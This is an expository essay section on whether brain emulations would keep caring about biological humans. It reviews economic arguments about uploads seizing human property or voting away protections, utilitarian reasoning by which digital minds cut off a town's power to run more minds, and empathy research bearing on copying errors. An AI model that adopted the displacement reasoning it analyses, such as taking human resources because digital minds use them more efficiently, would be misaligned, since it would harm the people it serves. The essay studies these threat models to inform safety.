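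Hanson expects employers to favour docile, conformist people, as he thinks large organisations already do. He also suggests that near-subsistence wages would bring back the strong social and religious pressures of farming communities. Docile ems might obey the law and leave biological humans alone, but they might also obey an employer who told them to cut off a town's water. Fitch asked whether ems could protect humans by signing contracts before their creation, perhaps promising to leave Earth after a year and a half. Hanson replied that this was "just not going to work".

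An em that earned only its running costs would have nothing to give to biological humans, however much it cared about them. Richer ems could afford to be generous, but might fall behind those that weren't. As an illustration, suppose two families of uploads start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income and doubles its wealth every month. The other gives a fifth of its income to biological humans, so its wealth grows by 80% a month. After 20 months, the ratio of their fortunes is

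$$\left(\frac{1.8}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The generous family now has about 11% of the two families' combined wealth, but it is more than 100,000 times richer than when it started. Its gifts have grown by the same factor, so biological humans have benefited greatly. They are in danger only if the selfish family, which is eight times as rich, decides to take what they have. The generous family could keep up by reinvesting everything and giving later, but people who needed help in the meantime would get none.

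Biological humans might do much of the selecting. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that they would initially decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. He expects most ems to be, in effect, slaves, because he thinks most people feel little sympathy for non-humans. Hanson replies there that most people in history were not slaves, even under strong competition, and that threats of pain motivate only the most routine physical work. Caplan counters that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked very effectively in fear of death.

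Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that engineers an emulation called Emma to be loyal. It builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then tricks her into believing she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory and adjust her mind. They also make her averse to reflecting on her own values. This stage of testing takes about ten million years of her experience but less than two calendar years. The company then begins renting her out. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment would plausibly wrong her. Her kindness to humans, like that of any edited upload, would be no evidence of how faithful copies would treat them.

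### Why uploads might leave humans their property

Hanson thinks there is "a reasonable hope" that biological humans would become like retirees. They would lose their jobs but might for a while own most of the em economy, and its growth would make them rich. Caplan remarks on Econlib that, on this account, ems would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders, such as General Motors' majority shareholders, who don't assemble the cars themselves.

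Ems might respect this arrangement if they used the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and had human friends and relatives. An em that seized a pensioner's shares would give every other owner a reason to worry. In the Overcoming Bias post *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to retired people. Many of them thought that only empathy stops younger people from killing retirees and taking their things, but he thinks there are economic reasons too. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties have long helped people keep the peace with others who look and act differently. None of this requires ems to care about humanity, so Hanson's hope could still be realized even if most ems had stopped caring.

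A commenter on *Retiring Humans* raises the serious difficulty that robots could easily tell who was one of them and who was human. Thieves threaten everyone's property when nobody knows who the next victim will be, but a rule that let uploads take property only from biological humans would leave every upload's property safe. Uploads would have a selfish reason to oppose such a rule only if seizing human property would damage their shared banks and courts, or if they expected a later rule to discriminate among uploads, perhaps between fast ones and slow ones.

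Uploads might be able to vote out the laws that protect humans rather than break them. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that people who admit many immigrants to a democracy might worry that the newcomers would vote to overturn the laws that let the existing residents prosper. Uploads that could copy themselves might soon be a majority. Scientific American calls *The Age of Em* too optimistic, arguing that clever uploads should be able to find a way to take all the income of biological humans, who would then die out unless the uploads gave them welfare.

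Hanson's hope also does little for people who own nothing. In his scenario, those without investments, charity or government support would starve once they could not earn a living. Bostrom fears that even the owners might barely get by on small savings, but the organiser writes in the notes in *Superintelligence 18* that this is unlikely if humans have some capital, protect most of it from theft and fraud, and don't have too many children.

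Caplan's main objection on Econlib is that the ems would have so long to change their minds. Hanson expects them to live through millennia in one calendar year, or roughly a hundred generations. If each generation has just a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance that at least one of them does so within the year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 39\%$$

Caplan puts the figure at around 40% and concludes that biological humans would probably not survive much beyond the first year. That doesn't quite follow, since 40% is less than an even chance and people can survive a robbery, though people with no jobs might not survive it for long. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope rather than a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last only a year or two.

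The result depends heavily on speed. At five times human speed, a 25-year generation would take five calendar years, so the same 0.5% risk per generation would come to only 0.1% a year. The result also depends on the risk staying the same in every generation, but a long peace might make each new generation less likely to break it.

### Copies that die for one another

Hanson's ems mostly look after themselves. Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of self-sacrificing copies. A superorganism could save a worker's mind when it was most rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times. Its members would consent to deletion, whereas workers who feared it would try to escape. Superorganisms could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and keep only those that learned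 best. When wages barely covered running costs, even a modest advantage would let them outbid other uploads for hardware. A country that banned superorganisms might soon be much weaker than one that allowed them.

An upload might accept deletion because it regarded the survival of a near-identical copy as its own, or because it cared about a cause, as a soldier might accept death for one. Even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other. If it made two copies and valued them equally, it would not want either to benefit at the other's expense.

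This argument gives members no reason to care about outsiders. Copies that sacrificed themselves for one another could still let a village's crops fail by taking its water to cool their computers. But the group would be good at keeping whatever concern for outsiders it started with, because each copy would be deleted before its values could drift. If the founder cared about humanity, the group might still do so after a billion copies. Shulman therefore suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations for benevolence. He also warns that competition could force groups to adopt alterations that raise productivity but risk insanity or a change of values.

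Hanson doubts that such groups would get very large. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he notes that people share values more closely within a team or firm than within a nation. Copies that did different jobs would adapt to them and grow apart. A group that kept replacing its copies with one standard version would lose what the copies had learned, and might have no easy way to merge that learning into a single mind. He thinks property rights and contracts could secure most of the same gains. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes a huge potential for conflict when ems' lives are ended this way, although short-lived copies would have little time to plan a rebellion.

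This disagreement matters to biological humans because many small groups would need laws to deal with one another, and humans might benefit from the same laws. A single group that controlled a whole country wouldn't need such laws, so humans there would depend entirely on its values.

### How altruists could displace humanity

An upload could care about everyone and still decide that biological humans should get less. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use *super-beneficiary* to mean a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose.

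Digital minds might become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They could be cheaper to run than a human body is to feed and house, and they could fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Engineers might also design minds that never got bored with pleasures, or that had desires that were very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. A faithful upload would have only the first two advantages. Unless it were augmented, it would get bored on a virtual beach about as quickly as the original person would have on a real one.

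Utilitarians think we should bring about the greatest total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They do not recommend this themselves.

Digital minds with ordinary human values might reach a similar conclusion if the difference in efficiency were large enough. Most people would spend a good deal to help a group of disabled people live well, but if that cost a trillion dollars, some might prefer to let the group die out humanely and spend the money on others. Digital minds could come to think of biological humans in the same way without hating them.

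Suppose uploads share a power grid with a town of 1,000 biological humans, who need 1% of its output. The upload in charge can either supply the town or use that power to run more digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would make digital minds 120 times as energy-efficient. At that rate, one year of the town's share would support either 1,000 years of human life or 120,000 years of digital life.

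| How the upload decides | Power for the town | Years of human life | Years of digital life |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts every year of life equally | None | 0 | 12,000,000 |
| It counts a human year as 100 digital years | None | 0 | 12,000,000 |
| It counts a human year as 200 digital years | 1% | 1,000 | 11,880,000 |
| It respects the town's legal right to 1% of the power | 1% | 1,000 | 11,880,000 |

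The upload in the second row cares about each human a hundred times as much as about each digital mind, and it still cuts the town off. It would supply the town only if it gave a human year more than 120 times the weight of a digital one. Supplying the town would take just 1% of the digital minds' years, but an upload that always chooses the largest total would refuse even that.

With early uploads, the same reasoning would favour biological humans. At the 2026 memo's prices, running one upload for a year would cost at least $175 million. If a person can live on $10,000 a year, that money would support 17,500 people for a year, so an early upload that counted every year of life equally might feel obliged to switch itself off.

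### What could still protect biological humans

The calculation treats creating a new mind as being as good as keeping a living person alive. Many people disagree, and would say the upload has no duty to create digital minds at the town's expense. That objection would not help the town if the digital minds were already running and would have to stop. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that if we had duties only to people who already exist, we would have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. They find a weaker view more plausible, on which existing people count for more but future people still count.

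An upload might also feel special obligations to its biological relatives or the people who created it, just as many people pay for their grandparents' care without asking whether the money would produce more happiness elsewhere. Countries likewise give more help to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other races. Special ties might also lead an upload to keep the heating on in its home town but not in a town on another continent. They could even favour digital minds, since an upload might know its digital colleagues far better than it knew most of humanity.

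Rights could protect strangers too. Most people think a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. An upload that respected rights in this way might leave the town its electricity, no matter how many digital minds could use it. But such respect might weaken if the difference in efficiency became extreme. People who normally respect borders might favour taking something from a small, peaceful country that spent trillions of dollars on each citizen while people elsewhere starved.

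A right to keep property would not feed people who had none, and equal welfare payments could also become inadequate. If uploads kept multiplying and the government divided a fixed budget equally among all residents, each payment would eventually fall below what a biological human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair, since governments would presumably also restrict reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Parents might have to show that they could support their children, and anyone who copied themselves might have to share one vote with the copies.

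The welfare of different minds is also hard to compare. In standard decision theory, a utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome to represent how strongly an agent prefers it. But $au + b$, with any positive $a$, represents the same choices. We can therefore infer from an upload's choices that it wants electricity more than music, but not that it wants electricity more than a human does. Without some further way to compare them, we can't say that a digital year and a human year are equally good.

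Doubts about whether uploads feel anything could matter even more. In the illustration, someone who thought digital minds had less than about a 0.8% chance (one in 120) of being conscious would expect more total welfare from supplying the town. But the decision-maker is an upload, who would probably be convinced that it was conscious.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* raises a different problem. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but they expect super-beneficiaries partly because digital minds would be so numerous. If each of 120 uploads would lose no more than one townswoman would, an upload can favour the 120 over her only by adding up the losses of separate individuals. Some philosophers reject that kind of addition, though they might still favour a single mind that would lose 120 times as much as she would.

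Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would have made the world much richer. The difficulty is making the agreement last once humans are weak. One way might be to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it, though Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent.

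### Fellow uploads, humans and all sentient beings

Unselfish uploads could treat the town very differently depending on whom they cared about. In a hard winter, an upload devoted to its fellow uploads might give up its own computing time to keep them running and leave the houses cold. One devoted to humanity would heat the houses first. An upload that cared about everything that can feel might heat the barns as well, or it might cut off both the houses and the barns to run more digital minds.

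Living people already disagree about whom to count. On Econlib (2016), Caplan complains that when Hanson writes about his readers' "descendants", he means ems, while almost everyone else would mean biological humans. In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan reports that Hanson rated human extinction before the arrival of ems a 2 and reaching the em stage a 5, or 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan replied that the death of humanity would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that in practice Hanson would surely be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knows. A faithful copy of Hanson would at first share his ratings and, if Caplan is right, would also be horrified by such an outcome.

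## What a copy might leave out: bodies, brain chemistry and imperfect copies

Whether a copy of Hanson would be horrified by the death of everyone he knows depends partly on what the engineers managed to copy. When people are horrified, their hearts race and their stomachs turn. An upload might not have even a simulated heart or stomach, and the engineers might have got its brain chemistry slightly wrong. Some sceptics conclude that a mind without hunger, pain or hormones would stop caring about people who have them. Nobody can test this on an upload, but there is indirect evidence from living people who lack one kind of bodily signal, and from volunteers who have taken drugs that change how they respond to other people's pain.

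### People who have never felt pain

A woman who sees a stranger trap his hand in a car door will probably wince. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) describes a "shared representations" theory that would explain why. According to the theory, she understands what he feels by partly re-creating it, using the same brain processes that produce her own pain. Brain scans show activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. If empathy worked only in this way, an upload that could not feel pain might be unmoved by anyone else's.

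Tully and Petrinovic point out that scans alone cannot prove the theory, because one brain region can do several jobs. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, offer a more direct test because they have been unable to feel pain since birth. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger and colleagues, 2006) compared such patients with other people. The patients rated painful situations described in words much as the others did, and were about as likely to see pain in a facial expression. But when some videos showed a painful event without letting viewers see or hear the victim's reaction, the patients rated the pain lower and found the event less upsetting.

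An upload that couldn't feel pain might have the same blind spot. It might respond like anyone else when it read about families stranded on rooftops or saw their faces, yet underestimate their suffering if it saw only silent aerial footage of the flood.

The patients also differed from one another more than the other participants did. Those with more emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be worse, while Danziger and colleagues found no such link among people who could feel pain. Perhaps experiencing pain teaches even unempathetic people how much an injury hurts, and people without that experience have to rely on empathy. If so, removing the ability to feel pain would make little difference to an empathetic upload and more to an unempathetic one.

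Danziger and two colleagues later scanned patients' brains. According to the review *Walking a fine line*, seeing someone else in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in the patients too, so these regions can respond to pain that the viewer has never felt. A British Psychological Society digest reports that, in the patients only, empathy scores rose with activity in regions that help people take someone else's perspective. The patients may have been working out a feeling they could not re-create. Other researchers scanned a woman with missing body parts while she watched people feel pain in parts she did not have. Her insula still responded, but her primary sensory cortex did not.

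People can therefore care about others in pain without being able to feel pain themselves. An upload might even have an advantage over Danziger's patients, because it would remember what pain was like. But the patients grew up among people who told them when something ought to hurt, and they could still get hungry, tired and ill. A bodiless upload would lose all its bodily signals, not only pain.

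### Losing touch with the body

People with spinal cord injuries have lost a wider range of bodily signals, and most lost them as adults, as an upload would. If emotions depend on the brain sensing a pounding heart or clenched muscles, these injuries should weaken emotions.

The evidence for this is mixed. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues on people whose injuries were complete. These patients had difficulty judging their own emotional response to scenes that would frighten or anger most people, but they recognised emotions in faces normally.

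Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, expected spinal cord injuries to blunt empathy as well. They showed photographs of people in happy, neutral and distressing situations to 20 patients and 20 uninjured people of similar age, sex and education. Participants rated how strongly they felt about each person and how agitated the picture made them. The two groups did not differ reliably on either measure, and patients with more severe injuries did not feel less than the others. On a questionnaire, the patients rated themselves as better at taking other people's perspective, averaging 24.6 against 21.2. Patients who had lived with their injuries for longer responded less strongly to happy pictures and were less agitated by happy and neutral ones. Guadagni and colleagues did not report a similar decline for the distressing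 pictures, which matter most for concern.

Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*. Their 15 patients scored lower than 15 uninjured people for perspective-taking (16.4 against 20.6) and for concern about others (16.7 against 20.4). The patients also took longer to classify a picture of a needle touching a hand as painful (942 milliseconds against 790), but were not slower with pictures of a cotton bud.

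All 15 of these patients lived with chronic pain, which the earlier team had not considered. The more unpleasant a patient's pain had been over the previous eight months, the less concern for others the patient reported. Galli and colleagues suggest that constant pain makes people focus on themselves. If so, the patients lacked concern because they felt too much pain, and an upload without pain would not have the problem. But this is a correlation in only 15 patients. It cannot show whether one caused the other, and a third factor such as poor sleep could explain both. The questionnaires also record how caring people believe they are, which may differ from how much they help.

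Spinal injuries leave the brain with plenty of contact with the body. The patients could still feel their faces, and hormones still reached their brains through the blood. In one forum exchange, a contributor observed that people who have been paralysed all their lives are capable of love. Another replied that love is useful to a creature that needs comfort and could easily die, because it moves others to look after it, and that a digital mind would need love less. The patients' cases cannot settle this dispute, because although they lost sensation, they were no less fragile than other people and still had all their earlier reasons to want help, and probably more.

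The reply also concerns an upload's situation more than what it is made of. Love may have evolved because it was useful, but people do not stop loving a parent who can no longer do anything for them. A faithful upload might likewise keep loving people who are no longer useful to it, at least at first.

### Painkillers and sympathy

The forum contributor who thought a digital mind would have less need of love also objected to the idea that a copied brain would keep its owner's values. The contributor argued that a man given a constant supply of cocaine would change his values even though his brain was the same. The other contributor answered that cocaine works by changing the brain, just as seawater would change what an engine can do. That answer is right, but it means engineers would have to reproduce the conditions a brain normally works in as well as the brain itself. Experiments with much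 milder drugs give some idea of how exact they would have to be.

Dominik Mischkowski and two colleagues gave healthy students either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or a placebo. Neither the students nor the people testing them knew who had taken the drug. As Tully and Petrinovic describe it, the students then heard short, loud blasts of noise and rated how unpleasant the noise was for them and would be for another student. Those who had taken paracetamol gave lower ratings for both and felt less concern for the other student. The students also watched what they thought was an online ball game in which two players left out a third. Those on paracetamol thought the rejected player was less hurt, and they were less troubled by the rejection.

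The drug reduced the students' own feelings about others more than their estimates of what others felt. Its effect on their own discomfort accounted statistically for their lower sympathy over the noise, but not over the ball game. Paracetamol therefore seems to do more than remove the pain that people use to imagine the pain of others. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, later found that the drug also makes people share less in someone else's happiness. An upload whose emotions engineers had set slightly too low might, like these students, know that the flood victims were suffering but mind a little less.

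Merely believing they have taken a painkiller can also make people less sympathetic. In an experiment that Tully and Petrinovic cite, a placebo reduced participants' own pain and their empathy for other people's pain by similar amounts. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023), in *A pill as a quick solution*, report that naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, reversed both effects. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports that 45 people whose right hands had been numbed with a fake painkilling gel felt no less for strangers with injured right hands, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This fits the scan of the woman with missing body parts, and suggests that an upload would not need a simulated hand to sympathise with someone who had hurt theirs.

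Feeling less sympathy might not lead people to help less. Banwinkler and colleagues cite a preprint in which people who believed they had taken a painkiller were less willing to make a physical effort to spare someone else painful shocks. But their own survey of 940 people, mostly young women in Austria and Germany, found no link between how often people took painkillers and how empathetic or helpful they said they were. People with a more casual attitude to taking painkillers reported being slightly less helpful and concerned, but this attitude accounted for less than 3% of the differences between people. The link might also reflect a careless personality rather than an effect of the pills.

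The survey offers only mild reassurance about uploads. Respondents took a painkiller about once a fortnight on average, and the body clears a dose of paracetamol within a day. An upload without pain would lack it permanently. Regular opioid users come closer to that state and show less concern for others, but they also differ from other people in many other ways.

There is also reason to expect the opposite effect. The students in the paracetamol experiment were not in pain to begin with. Tully and Petrinovic think that people in pain would probably become more sympathetic after taking a painkiller, because pain makes it harder to attend to anyone else. They mention nursing-home residents with dementia who became more sociable on paracetamol. An upload that never had a headache might wince less at other people's injuries but have more patience with their troubles.

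### The price of a stranger's pain

People can rate their sympathy for others without giving anything up. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, measured something closer to the willingness to hurt people. They first found an electric shock that each volunteer considered mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between options with different amounts of money and different numbers of shocks. The volunteer always got the money, but in some of the choices an anonymous stranger would get the shocks. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out, so the volunteers had a reason to choose honestly.

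The researchers used these choices to work out how much each volunteer disliked causing pain. If we leave out an adjustment for the extra weight that people give to losses, the value $\Delta V$ of switching from one option to another is

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ is the volunteer's aversion to harm. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. The volunteer is indifferent when $\Delta V$ is zero, which gives a price per shock:

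$$\frac{\Delta m}{\Delta s} = \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

If we count money in pounds, a $\kappa$ of 0.3 means that a volunteer counts each shock as equal to losing about 43p. Each volunteer has one $\kappa$ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

Volunteers who took a placebo priced the stranger's pain about 10p a shock higher than their own. This is encouraging if engineers copy people like them, although the result concerns one stranger in the same experiment, not eight billion people. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may be cautious because they cannot be sure how bad a shock feels to someone else. An upload that felt certain it understood biological humans might lose that caution even if its chemistry stayed the same.

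In the first of two experiments, 89 people took either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effects of the brain chemical serotonin. In the second, 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises levels of another brain chemical, dopamine.

| Drug | Effect on the price of one's own pain | Effect on the price of a stranger's pain | Change in shocks to strangers |
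|---|---|---|---|
| Citalopram | Rose from 35p to 60p a shock | Rose from 44p to 73p a shock | About 35 fewer |
| Levodopa | No clear change | No clear change, but no longer reliably higher than the price of one's own pain | About 10 more |

Neither drug changed how much the shocks hurt. Citalopram made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, including themselves, so they became more careful but not more selfless. Levodopa removed the extra consideration people usually gave the stranger. An upload with the equivalent of too much dopamine might therefore stop putting others first but otherwise seem mostly normal. An employer or a friend would find it hard to notice ten extra shocks spread over a long series of choices.

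The citalopram result is stronger than the levodopa result, which only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A direct comparison of the two drugs' effects on selflessness did not pass it. Even so, the experiments suggest that concern for others has several parts, which could go wrong separately. Engineers who checked only that an upload was reluctant to hurt people could miss a change in whose pain it cared about most.

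### Months on a drug

An error in an upload's chemistry would persist, so experiments in which people take a drug for weeks or months are a better comparison than single-dose experiments. The results of long-term use can't simply be extrapolated from those of a single dose.

In *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses*, Rütgen, Pletti and colleagues (2019) studied 29 people with depression before and after three months on antidepressants, along with 35 healthy people who took none. All watched videos of patients who appeared to be undergoing painful treatment with loud noise. Before taking antidepressants, the depressed people responded like the healthy group. Afterwards, they found the videos less unpleasant to watch, and brain regions associated with empathy were less active. Their estimates of how the patients felt had not changed,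 and electric shocks they received themselves hurt as much as before.

Crockett measured what people would do to avoid causing pain, while Rütgen measured how bad they felt when they saw it. The results look opposite, even though most of the drugs in both experiments act on serotonin in the same way, but someone can become calmer about suffering and still refuse to cause it. The depressed people became less distressed, while their self-reported concern on a standard questionnaire barely changed, from 14.7 to 15.0. If an upload's chemistry had the same effect, it might seem unmoved by a friend's bad news but still send money.

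Nobody in this experiment took a placebo for three months, so the drugs may not have caused the change. The people whose depression improved most also had the largest drop in distress, which could mean that recovering from depression makes other people's pain easier to bear. The review *Downsides to the empathic brain?* treats the interpretation as preliminary for a similar reason.

Patients often say that antidepressants numb their emotions. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a set of interviews in which 220 people discussed their experience of these drugs, and most of those who felt numb blamed the medication. Some researchers think part of the numbness is depression that the drugs haven't cured, because in a survey of 669 patients, numbness was more common among those who were still depressed. Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid this problem,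 and a few have looked at how people learn.

Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave volunteers either a placebo or escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, for at least three weeks. The review *SSRIs* reports that those taking escitalopram responded less to feedback in two learning tasks. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* describes a trial with 64 healthy volunteers in which the drug reduced how much people learned from punishment. These tasks didn't involve kindness, but people also learn how to treat others from feedback, such as a friend's anger after a thoughtless remark. An upload that learned less from such moments could begin as considerate as the original and then fail to adjust to people whose lives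 had become very different from its own.

### Copying how a brain learns

A copy can therefore go wrong in a way that would be invisible when it woke up. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI separates a brain's momentary activity from the rules by which it changes. In the notation of the 2008 roadmap, a single rule $f$ turns a brain's state into its next state. We can split the state into the current activity $a$ and the strengths of the connections $w$, and split the rule in the same way:

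$$a(t+1) = f_a(I, a(t), w(t)) \qquad w(t+1) = f_w(a(t), w(t))$$

The first rule works over milliseconds and determines what the upload thinks and does next. The second works over minutes to weeks, as connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear, and determines what the upload learns and what sort of person it becomes. Most existing models of brains leave out the second rule and hold $w$ fixed. A human copy built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. It would also be unlikely to lose its concern for humanity, because it could not change its mind about anything.

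Scientists have understood the basic physics of the first rule for decades. The second depends on molecular machinery that they understand much less well and have no good way to observe in action. The microscopes that can resolve individual connections destroy the tissue, so they cannot show how the same connection changes over a day. Researchers can repeatedly measure brain cells in a dish, but those cells may not behave as they would in a head.

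Evidence from living people suggests that errors in copying how a brain learns and processes emotion would damage character more than errors in copying its momentary activity. Patients who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so momentary activity seems to withstand considerable damage. But antidepressants alter how people process emotions, tranquillisers such as Valium interfere with memory, and changing one building block of a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo infers that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble someone who had been taking a drug for years, still coherent and recognisable to friends but with a different temperament. A worse error might push it into a state that no living brain could reach, where evidence from drug experiments would not apply.

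A small error of this kind could do a lot of damage over time. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a woman's willingness to help strangers rises by 2% each time someone is grateful and falls by 2% each time someone lets her down. After 100 experiences of each kind, it stands at

$$(1.02 \times 0.98)^{100} \approx 96\%$$

of its original level. Now suppose that her copy is perfect except that it learns half as much from gratitude. The same 200 experiences leave it with

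$$(1.01 \times 0.98)^{100} \approx 36\%$$

On the first day, nobody could use a test of kindness to tell the copy from the woman. A year later the copy might seem bitter, and its friends would probably blame its strange new life. If the scan had destroyed the woman's brain, they could not easily check whether they were right, because nobody could see how she would have changed over the same year.

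The error might also affect every upload at once. The memo suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring, so engineers might work out the learning rules once and use them for everybody, with minor adjustments. A mistake in those rules could then slowly make a whole population of uploads colder in the same way, which would make them poor judges of one another. Choosing kinder people to scan would only delay the problem. But engineers who discovered the mistake could correct it for every upload. The correction would change only future learning, so the uploads would keep any bitterness they had already acquired unless someone restored them from earlier backups.

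Errors could just as well make uploads kinder. Citalopram made people more reluctant to hurt a stranger, and a wrong learning rule could leave an upload too compassionate to do its job. But its employers would probably fix that error sooner than one that only made it less compassionate.

### Imitating a person without copying the brain

No one can yet compare an upload with the person copied, but researchers have begun to compare people with language models that imitate them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to show how consistent their own answers were. On a survey of social attitudes, the models matched people's answers 85%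 as well as the people matched their own.

The models did less well at economic games. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. Park and colleagues measured how closely the models' choices followed those of the people they imitated, and divided this by how closely people's choices followed their own earlier ones:

$$\text{normalised correlation} = \frac{r(\text{model}, \text{person})}{r(\text{person}, \text{person two weeks later})}$$

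The models scored 0.66, where 1 would mean predicting people as well as they predicted themselves. If people's own choices had a correlation of 0.6 between the two sessions (a hypothetical figure), the models' choices would have a correlation of about 0.4 with theirs and would account for only about 16% of the differences in generosity between people.

A larger test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It compared people in 19 new studies with "digital twins" built from their answers to a long set of earlier questions. The average correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between individuals. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. This is a serious flaw for studying motives, because a set of twins could get the average gift right while leaving out the few people who give everything away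 and the few who would take whatever they could.

Even a twin with a perfect score would be weaker evidence than an emulation because, like the language model trained on a diary, it might contain nothing that works like the person's motives. It might predict that a woman will give away £4 based only on what people with her job and opinions usually give. Her own reasons would matter once her circumstances changed, since people who give out of sympathy make different choices when nobody is watching from people who give to look good.

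The scoring method would still be useful. If engineers one day made an upload without destroying the original person, they could ask both to play the dictator game. They would expect the upload's choices to match the person's as closely as her own choices matched those she had made two weeks earlier. A low score would reveal a bad copy at once, but a high score would show only that the copy had started well, because a fault in how it learned might take years to change how much it gave.

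## Power, wealth and the sense of a continuing self

Even a perfect copy of a kind woman would wake up in circumstances nobody has lived in. She might control machines that a whole town depends on, or owe more for a day's computing than she used to earn in five years. She might go years without speaking to a biological human, or share her name and memories with several copies of herself. Psychologists have studied how living people treat others after milder versions of most of these changes. Nobody has been copied, but people differ in how much of their present self they expect to remain in thirty years, and those who expect to change may be more generous.

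### Does power corrupt?

Many people, Dearnaley among them, expect power to corrupt uploads. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a well-known 2006 paper by the social psychologist Adam Galinsky and three colleagues, suggested one way this might happen. The researchers asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view.

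Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried the E task in person and with American and British volunteers online. Only the online Americans leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio, which would be 1 if power made no difference, was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. This range is consistent with no effect or a moderate effect in either direction.

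In another of the 2006 experiments, 42 students read about a colleague who had eaten a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, and who then emailed the friend that it was "marvelous". The students knew the colleague was being sarcastic, but the friend did not. Students who had remembered having power were more likely to assume that the friend would see the sarcasm. Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 3* (2016), a joint project that tested ten psychological effects on 20 groups of students and one group recruited online. With almost 3,000 participants, the difference between the high-power and low-power groups was 0.03 standard deviations, down from 0.77 in the original experiment.

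Students who write about a time they had power over someone are only remembering power, and they may guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi and colleagues compared the memory exercise with a method that gave people control over resources, in an online study of 1,632 participants. According to the summary published with their data, *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, power made people slightly more willing to take risks when nothing depended on their answers, but it had no significant effect on either of two measures in which the risks were real. The study was about risk, not kindness, but it gives a reason to distrust any experiment in which powerful people only say what they would do.

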